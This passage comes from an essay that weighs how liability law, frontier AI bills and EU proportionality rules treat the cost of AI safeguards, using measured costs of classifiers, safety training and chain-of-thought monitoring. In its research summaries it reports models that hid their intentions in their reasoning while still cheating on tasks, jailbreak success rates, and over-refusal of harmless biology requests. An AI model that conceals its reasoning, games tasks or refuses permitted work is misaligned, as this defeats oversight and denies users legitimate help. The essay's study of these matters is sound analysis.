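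Posner gave a more fundamental reason for caution in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak and negligence law already gives companies a reason to be careful. In his view, strict liability is useful when care cannot remove the danger and the company might instead move the activity or do less of it. Porcaro's own example is vulnerable to this argument, because he writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards, which sounds like ordinary carelessness. The Future of Life Institute answers that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence. That is a good argument for making developers disclose evidence or bear the burden of proof, but it supports strict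 liability only if those remedies would not be enough.

Critics also fear that liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would deter a developer only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when society should want caution. This reply is convincing for benefits that customers pay for. But if a model helped scientists cure a disease, many of the people who gained would never pay the developer. A company that had to pay for all the harm but was paid for only part of the benefit could hold back a model that was worth releasing.

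Weil also acknowledges that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that courts might struggle to enforce judgments against them there. Because no company could pay for the largest catastrophes, he proposes punitive damages for smaller incidents that could easily have become much worse.

### Europe's defence for undiscoverable defects

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, imposes strict liability for defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person need not prove carelessness, but must show that the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume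 a defect once the claimant shows that one is likely.

The directive does not list the cost of a precaution among the circumstances that courts must consider in deciding whether a product is defective. It does allow a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The European Court of Justice held in 1997, under the previous directive, that the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the rest of the industry does. A developer therefore could not rely on the defence merely because the defect would have been expensive to find or its rivals had also missed it. Member states may remove the defence, subject to conditions.

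The period covered by the defence extends beyond the product's release for as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it may therefore have to keep up with new discoveries about the model's flaws.

The hardest AI cases may involve flaws that developers know about but cannot fix. The English High Court faced a similar problem in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a case about patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence for undiscoverable defects did not apply once the risk was known, and that it did not matter that nobody could have avoided it. Later English judges have been more willing to consider whether a manufacturer could have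 made a product safer. Under the stricter 2001 approach, a developer that knows users can talk its model out of its safeguards could not call that weakness undiscoverable, even if no developer had found a fix.

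## What AI laws and bills say about cost

Liability rules take effect after someone has been hurt. Legislators have also tried to set in advance how much safety a frontier developer must provide. The American states that tried this settled for requiring developers to publish what they do. The main federal bill sets a required level of safety, but a commercially successful model could usually meet it without any safeguards. In the European Union, a general legal principle limits how much a regulator may demand.

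| American law or proposal | Level of safety required | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Reasonable care against critical harms | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own published framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | At first, no "unreasonable risk of critical harm"; now the developer's own framework | Amended in March 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
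| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk, for the largest developers | Sent to two House committees in July 2026; revision announced in November |
| Senate negotiators' bill | A duty of care | No published text as of mid-September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No level in the reported terms | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |

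### From reasonable care to disclosure

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but in August 2024 legislators replaced that phrase with "reasonable care", the standard courts already apply in negligence cases.

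The bill listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The list did not include cost, but none of the four was conclusive, and a court applying reasonable care would normally weigh the burden of a precaution anyway. The invented developer would probably have had to adopt measure A and could have left out B and C. The fourth might have mattered most, because a failure to investigate would have counted directly against a company that chose not to find out how dangerous its model was.

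Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Unlike a reasonable-care standard, this rule depended on how dangerous the model was. A company that had taken every reasonable precaution would still have had to hold back a very dangerous model.

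The clause gave no test for an unreasonable risk. Negligence lawyers often call a risk unreasonable when the defendant could have removed it at an acceptable cost. On that reading, the invented model is unreasonably risky without A and acceptable with it. But a court could also have read the clause as an upper limit on risk, like the one HSE applies to major industrial sites, and the remaining chance of 5 in 10,000 a year might still have been too high. Courts will not have to choose between these readings, because the amendments of March 2026 removed the clause and brought the act close to SB 53.

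Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's risk thresholds and mitigations, but the statute does not specify how low the thresholds must be or how much the mitigations must achieve. The invented developer could comply by committing in its framework to all three measures or only to A.

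The developer would have to deliver C once it had promised it, which gives a careful company a reason to promise less. A cynical company might prefer to pay the penalty, because it is at most $1 million per violation and C costs $50 million a year.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework even if nobody has decided how safe the framework must make the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups all three state statutes as laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On that description, none of them sets a required level of mitigation.

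### The FRONTIER Act's definition

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members of the House. The bill was referred to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor.

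The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as SB 53 does. For "very large" developers, it adds a standard that someone other than the developer applies. The bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

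Each very large developer must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Department of Commerce licenses. The verifier gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It reports at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its report must identify any failure to reach acceptable levels of mitigation and recommend the corrective actions needed to reach them. These duties also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

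The definition also applies to the verifiers. To license one, the Under Secretary must find its methods adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if those models fall short, unless the verifier caught the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

### The definition applied to the invented developer

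This is a whole-activity test. Without safeguards, the invented model has an expected loss of $10 million a year. If the model is worth more than that, its benefits outweigh its risk, and the developer can pass without any of the three measures, even A, the only one worth its cost. Customers pay $50 billion a year for the model, 5,000 times the expected loss, so it passes. It would pass even if the $10 billion incident were certain to happen every year.

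The test matters only when the possible loss is enormous. If the chance of the incident is 1 in 1,000 a year, it would have to cost $50 trillion for the expected loss to match $50 billion of benefits. Suppose it would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy.

| Measures adopted | Yearly chance of the incident | Expected yearly loss | Do benefits of $50 billion outweigh it? |
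|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 in 10,000 | $100 billion | No |
| A | 5 in 10,000 | $50 billion | No, they are equal |
| A and B | 3 in 10,000 | $30 billion | Yes |
| A, B and C | 2 in 10,000 | $20 billion | Yes |

The developer would now need A and B, whatever they cost. It could still leave out C, although C would prevent $10 billion of expected loss for $50 million. The Hand formula, ALARP and the feasibility standard would all require C here.

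The FRONTIER Act's definition has one advantage over those tests. If no affordable safeguard existed and the expected loss stayed at $100 billion, the developer would fail to meet the definition, whereas the Hand formula would let it release the model. Radiation protection has the same advantage but also includes a marginal test, which the Act's definition lacks. Congress could add one with a sentence requiring developers to take every measure whose cost is not disproportionate to the risk it removes.

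The definition does not include a safeguard's cost to the developer. That cost can matter indirectly, since a safeguard that makes a model refuse legitimate requests reduces the model's anticipated benefits. A verifier would then have to count the lost usefulness but could ignore the money, staff and computing power used for the safeguard.

### How a strict verifier might read it

The result depends on whose benefits count and what the verifier compares the model with, and the definition specifies neither. If the old model were still on sale and the new one were worth only $2 billion a year more to customers, a verifier who counted only that improvement would weigh $2 billion against the risk instead of $50 billion. The invented model would still pass by a factor of 200. If the incident cost $500 billion, the factor would fall to four, and an error in the estimated probability could reverse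 the result.

The word "ensure" could also make the test stricter. A verifier might require confidence that the benefits exceed the risk, not just a best guess. Suppose again that the incident would cause $500 billion in losses and the benefits are $50 billion. If the verifier could not rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 10, a hundred times the developer's estimate, the expected loss might be as high as the benefits, and the developer would have to do more testing or add safeguards. The text would support this reading, though a developer could reply that the bill refers to "anticipated" benefits and risks, which suggests ordinary estimates.

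Other wording weakens the test. The bill counts a catastrophic risk only if it is "foreseeable and material". It must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
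- evades the control of its developer or user.

If a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year did not count as "material", the comparison would exclude the invented incident, and any useful model would pass. A very unlikely disaster affects the result only if its full size is counted, but a materiality threshold could exclude it before anyone considers its size. A verifier could avoid this by treating a risk as material when its probability multiplied by its harm is large. The definition of catastrophic risk neither requires nor forbids this.

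The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes smaller harms. A model that caused a hundred separate incidents a year, each killing ten people, would kill 1,000 people a year without meeting it. The benzene rule and ordinary negligence law, by contrast, protect people whether they are hurt together or one at a time.

### Which developers face it

A developer counts as very large if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary cross-posted from the Canary Institute's blog, estimates that about five companies qualify. The invented developer would almost certainly qualify, but the smaller developer with the same risks and revenue of $100 million a year would not, however much it spent on AI development. The smaller developer might have to publish a framework and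 pay for an audit, but no verifier would assess whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but calls this a loophole, because a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue. He would change the bill so that meeting either threshold was enough. He also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power.

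King supports the bill mainly because it doesn't write today's technical standards into law. Licensed verifiers would decide what is adequate. They would compete for clients on speed, competence and price, and would have to satisfy the Department of Commerce or lose their licences. But a developer choosing its own verifier has a reason to prefer a lenient one, and the definition makes leniency hard to punish. If a verifier approved the invented model without any safeguards, the Under Secretary could not easily show that the model had fallen short of acceptable levels.

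Regulations could make up for some of this. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including that they cover how a developer incorporates widely accepted practices for reducing risk. If most frontier developers already used something like measure A, that requirement might lead a company to adopt it even though the definition did not require it. HSE's inspectors rely on good practice similarly.

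The bill uses a different standard for emergencies. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after making a written finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could last up to 90 days and be renewed with a new finding, and the Secretary would have to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. The summary mentions no comparison with benefits, so even a model worth $50 billion a year could be stopped. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that only the verifiers have a duty to refer such a risk to the Secretary, so there would be no equivalent early warning about the smaller developer's model. It also criticises the bill for requiring incident reports without giving the officials who read them any power to demand documents.

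The bill's penalties are large enough to affect a company's decisions. Breaking its transparency or verification rules could cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, about six times the yearly cost of A, B and C together.

The bill would stop states from imposing their own new obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier AI, but the sponsors' summary says it would preserve generally applicable laws, so ordinary negligence law would survive. A developer could therefore satisfy its verifier without adopting A and still lose a lawsuit for omitting it. The developer would show the jury the verifier's favourable report, but the injured people could reply that the verifier had never assessed whether A was worth its cost.

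### The November revision

The definition had already appeared in nearly the same words in June 2026, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft of almost 300 pages. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft as ranging from AI literacy to international standards. The July bill kept the rules for frontier models and dropped much of the rest.

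Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November. In her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised the full bill text later. Until that text is out, it is unclear whether the definition will stay. If its wording changed from "adequate to ensure that benefits outweigh risk" to "adequate to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable", the invented developer would go from needing none of the three measures to needing at least A.

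### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Senate negotiators have been working on a standard closer to SB 1047's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks. The bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks.

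The role of cost depends on how the senators word the duty. If they use "reasonable care", courts will consider the burden of precautions, and the hypothetical developer will need A. A duty to design a model "with the goal" of preventing catastrophe could be weaker, because a developer might satisfy it by showing it had tried. It could also be stronger if courts read it as putting prevention above expense, as the Supreme Court read the workplace safety law in the cotton dust case. Senators might also limit the duty to risks a developer already knows about, which would give companies another reason not to look for new ones.

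An earlier proposal uses the same phrase to protect different people. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, describes a duty of care to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. The victims of a computer worm or a biological weapon may never have used the model, so a duty owed only to users would not cover most of the losses in the invented example.

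By October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had set out a separate plan. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) presents six principles to guide laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. Developers can't tell what they must spend until such principles are written into law.

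Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The reported terms do not include a rule on how much a safeguard may cost before a developer can refuse it. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to hold a licence that the government can revoke, which puts some pressure on them to be strict, and Anthropic's draft would remove that pressure.

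### Proportionality as a limit on the regulator

In European Union law, proportionality protects companies from excessive demands by public authorities, unlike the reasonable care standard, which American courts use to decide whether a developer did too little. The principle of proportionality binds every EU institution, so it applies to the European Commission's AI Office when it supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024.

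Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in the journal *Science*, set out the test. Some of them work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity, and others work at research institutes and AI testing companies. A measure must meet three conditions:

- It is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim consistently and reaches a minimum level of effectiveness.
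- It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would be equally effective.
- It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

Suppose the AI Office wanted to demand measure B, which costs $8 million a year. B is suitable because it reduces the risk. It would not be necessary if another measure achieved the same reduction for $3 million. If there were no cheaper alternative, the AI Office would have to argue that a cost four times the benefit did not "clearly" outweigh it. Measure C, which costs fifty times its benefit, would be very hard to defend. Like a disproportion factor, the word "clearly" allows the cost to exceed the benefit by some margin, but nobody has put a number on that margin.

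Courts give regulators some latitude on these questions when the answer requires a complex technical assessment that judges could not easily repeat. A developer might therefore lose a challenge to B even if the judges would have decided differently. Proportionality also only limits what the AI Office can demand, so if the office asked for nothing, a developer would not breach the principle by doing nothing.

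### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues apply the proportionality principle to evaluations, the tests that developers of the most advanced models must run to assess systemic risks. The benefit of an evaluation is the information it gives about a risk. They propose judging this by whether the test resembles real conditions, detects meaningful changes in ability, relates closely to the risk and follows sound measurement practice. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and any interference with the company's business, systems or users.

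Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing evaluations.

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Burden | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after being shown the relevant code | Lowest | Failure is informative; success is only a weak sign of danger |
| BountyBench | Complete varied tasks in conditions closer to those of security experts | Higher, because several systems must work together | Distinguishes degrees of ability and kinds of failure |
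| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more diverse set of flaws from start to finish | Apparently the highest | Gives the most realistic and statistically reliable result |

None of the three tests can replace another. HonestCyberEval is cheaper but less informative than the others, and no cheaper test is as informative as CyberGym at its best. The regulator therefore has to decide how much extra information is worth paying for. It could start with HonestCyberEval and require the more expensive tests only if the model succeeds or other evidence suggests a higher risk, because a model that clearly fails when shown where to look is unlikely to succeed against real software.

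This procedure would save the most money on weaker models. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 would presumably have passed a screening test easily, and its developer would then have had to run the expensive tests. For frontier companies, the decision is increasingly how much of the most demanding testing to require.

Mougan and colleagues rank the burdens without pricing them and regard how to weigh information against burden as an unsolved problem. The example of the invented developer shows what pricing would involve. If the developer had underestimated the danger and left out A, a test that revealed the true figure would bring a net gain of $4 million a year. That gain could easily justify a $500,000 test, but not one that cost $20 million every year. Nobody knows before the test what it will reveal, so the regulator would have to multiply each possible gain by its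 probability.

Mougan and colleagues also argue that the regulator should judge a burden relative to the provider's size and capacity. A $20 million evaluation would cost the invented developer 0.04 per cent of its revenue and the smaller developer 20 per cent. Like a hardship defence, this rule could let the smaller developer test an equally dangerous model less thoroughly.

Two other parts of their proposal limit that effect. Under the first, the regulator should consider how far a provider's constraints are "self-inflicted", so a company that left itself only a week for testing could not complain that a longer test would delay its launch. Commissioner Carter gave the Sydney Olympics organisers a similar answer. Under the second, the regulator should give considerable weight to continuing to test until it has enough confidence in its estimate of the risk, because EU law includes a precautionary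 principle as well as proportionality. A conflict remains when a small company cannot pay for the test that would provide that confidence. A regulator could resolve it by paying for the test itself or by keeping the model off the market until someone pays for it.

### Acceptable risk in the AI Act and its code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to "assess and mitigate" the risks. It does not mention cost or set a level at which mitigation is enough, so somebody must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

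The Act is more specific about high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 9, their providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and ensure that they judge any remaining risk acceptable. A frontier developer's general-purpose model does not fall under Article 9 merely because it is powerful.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models use proportionality in two senses. Article 56 requires the measures in the official code of practice to be "proportionate to the risks", considering their severity and probability. A more dangerous model therefore needs more work, but this test does not compare a safeguard's cost with its benefit. Recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for obligations proportionate to the type of provider. It also calls for small companies to have simpler ways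 to comply, which should not involve excessive cost.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets more detailed rules for companies that choose to sign it. A signatory must define its own criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable, justify them, and apply them with a safety margin. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The code's recitals repeat that assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risks. They also invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

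That commitment contains no exception for expensive safeguards. If a signatory's model exceeds its limit and the only remedy costs fifty times the loss it would avoid, the signatory must pay for it or stop. The code therefore works like HSE's upper limit on risk, except that the company proposes the limit. Most criteria will be about what a model can do, since the code calls for risk tiers based on capabilities and makes probability estimates optional.

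Suppose, though, that the invented developer stated its criterion as a yearly chance of the incident, with the safety margin already included. It would need only measure A, at a cost of $1 million, to meet a limit of 5 in 10,000, but all three measures, at $59 million, to meet a limit of 2 in 10,000. The AI Office can dispute the developer's justification for the higher limit, and it can request mitigation where an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. If the Office tried to impose the lower limit, the developer could argue that the demand was disproportionate because measure C's cost clearly outweighed its benefit.

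## Experiments that measure what safeguards cost

A regulator must know measure B's cost to judge whether it clearly outweighs the benefit. The figures for A, B and C are invented, but since 2025 researchers have measured the cost of several real safeguards. They usually run a model with and without the safeguard, then compare how much computing power it uses, how many harmless requests it refuses or how well it scores on ability tests.

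### Screening for weapons requests

The most detailed figures concern classifiers, which are smaller models that check a conversation and block it if the user seems to be seeking dangerous help. Anthropic trained its classifiers on artificial examples written by a language model from a list of permitted and forbidden topics called a constitution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a version that covered chemical weapons. One classifier checked users' requests, and another checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers as the model wrote them. The baseline was the same model without classifiers, relying only on its training to refuse.

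The classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. They added 23.7 per cent to the computing power needed to answer ordinary queries. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The researchers also tried instructing a full-size Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the screening, but this used more computing power, raised the refusal rate by more and gave less protection.

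The refusal rate depended heavily on how many subjects the classifiers covered. An early prototype for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44 per cent of Claude.ai traffic. The improved method refused about 1.74 per cent for the same subjects, still more than four times the rate for chemical weapons alone.

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved most of the screening to a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers a model already produces internally as it writes. A typical probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a full classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the result with the first system.

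| | First system (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of queries |
| Model used to measure computing power | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.0 |
| Traffic used to measure refusals | 5,000 conversations | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because Opus is more expensive to run than Sonnet, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to its cost. But Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, and the new system used only 3.5 per cent as much computing power for screening, so the saving in computing power is real. The new design accounts for less of the fall in refusals. Their version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of live traffic, so most of the drop from 0.38 per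 cent must have come from other differences between the two studies, such as the thresholds or the traffic.

One intermediate version would have been a hard case for a marginal test. It used a single classifier to read both sides of the conversation, which took 50 per cent more computing power than the older design but halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. A developer might reasonably have rejected that version as too expensive, yet the final version lowered the rate to 0.005 with a small fraction of the computing power. The three rates are based on 13, 2 and 1 discoveries respectively, so the study measures the computing power these systems need much more precisely than their benefit.

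Google DeepMind found similar savings when screening for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that checking every conversation with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of running the service. They combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide, and cost about one-fiftieth as much. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team changed the probes' design. Training on long prompts instead would have raised training costs more than tenfold.

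### Refusals can rise with the danger

Computing power is now a small part of the cost of screening, but refusals can still be a serious burden. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, at the time its most capable generally available model, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model instead. Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05 per cent of queries, since a session can contain many queries and a redirected user may still get an answer. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately blocked many more probably harmless requests than at any earlier launch, to miss fewer dangerous ones.

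Biologists bore much of this burden. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards redirected almost all biology queries to the weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. By August the company had rewritten the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related redirections by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model.

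Outside testers found the same uneven burden. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18 per cent to 55.56 per cent. On a test of agentic work, the model passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself, and 22.0 per cent when the tester also counted the tasks its safeguards had diverted. An average over all users would hide most of the loss to scientists.

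Kelly, writing for the company Waxell, gives a cleaner comparison. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has lighter safeguards for trusted customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Fable scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 60.9 per cent. Moving from the lighter safeguards to the stricter ones therefore lowers the score by 5.1 points, which is the figure to use in a marginal test.

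Some refusals add little protection. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave several Claude models biological sequences to screen, some harmless and some from toxins. Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 per cent. Their refusal rates for toxins were much closer, at 82.8 and 76.4 per cent, and that difference could be due to chance. A developer defending refusal rates like Sonnet 5's would have to explain why it could not match Opus 4.8's lower rate on harmless sequences.

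Users may also pay for requests that a safeguard blocks. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology classifiers stopped before the model produced any output. It did this to deter coordinated attacks. A court that counted only the developer's burden, as Perry found courts usually do, would leave out both this charge and the answer the user didn't get.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

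A classifier leaves the model unchanged, but safety training can weaken the model's other abilities. Researchers noticed this in 2022 in models trained on human feedback. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study that found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models reduced these losses more than the other remedies in that study, though a slight loss remained.

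Newer models reason at length in writing before they answer, and safety training can damage that skill too. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model, on two sets of 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal came after long reasoning in the SafeChain set, and after the same short reasoning every time in the DirectRefusal set. They measured each copy's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

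| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with SafeChain cut harmful answers by 29.6 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers by another 30 points, nearly eliminating them, but lowered accuracy by a further 23.8 points, more than three times the loss for about the same gain in safety. This left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so lost ability was almost the only drawback.

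SafeChain's effects varied between models. It lowered a second model's accuracy on the science test by only 1 point. It lowered a third model's accuracy by 8 points, and that model's share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Later researchers have treated it as something to engineer away. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several approaches, one of which freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the model learns to refuse. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for safe answers, with the aim of improving safety without losing ability. It defines the tax in a way that allows for zero:

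safety tax = the larger of 0 and J(θ₀) − J(θ)

Here J is reasoning performance, θ₀ is the model's parameters before safety training, and θ is its parameters afterwards. A June 2026 survey, *EvalSafetyGap*, concludes that the evidence does not justify assuming an unavoidable loss of usefulness. A developer therefore couldn't cite DirectRefusal's 31-point loss as evidence that safety requires a loss that large, because the figure comes from one crude method.

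*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to measuring the cost of alignment effort itself. The paper tests adding artificial text to the data from which a model first learns, to make the model better aligned before any safety training. It reports only a marginal effect on the model's general abilities.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, lets a monitor look for signs of misconduct before the model acts. Keeping that reasoning informative can reduce the model's performance, a loss that *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, called a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained models partly on a monitor's verdict about their reasoning. A little of this training made the models more capable and better aligned, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while still cheating often. A developer may therefore have to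 give up the gains from such training to keep the reasoning trustworthy.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later used the same term for extra computing power. Researchers trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of initial training compute, then compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and a monitor could predict the smaller model's behaviour better. This approach takes extra computing power each time the model runs. Using that power to let the larger model reason for longer would give slightly more ability but less monitorability. The researchers trained each model only once and did not count the extra time users would wait.

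Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained an open model from OpenAI to reason more briefly, which saves computing power but leaves out steps a monitor might need. Another AI model rated the completeness and clarity of the reasoning from 0 to 4, and the average on a science test fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training recovered 56 per cent of that loss while giving up only about 20 per cent of the reduction in length. The trade-off was worse on competition mathematics, where further training recovered 24 per cent of the loss and gave up 27 per cent of the reduction. On the two other sets of questions they checked, the model answered at least as well as before.

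The same team also measured how much readability helps a monitor, using a smaller model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it. The monitor caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating before the new training and 37.4 per cent after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Few studies of safeguard costs report a benefit this directly, though catching cheating on programming tasks is very different from preventing an injury.

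Developers can sometimes get more readable reasoning without giving anything up. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that readability can improve by itself during ordinary training on tasks with checkable answers. Training with longer contexts may reduce that gain even as it raises performance, so a developer could later have to give up some performance to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI has committed to publishing monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models, which would let a regulator see whether readability is declining.

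### The price of monitoring and testing

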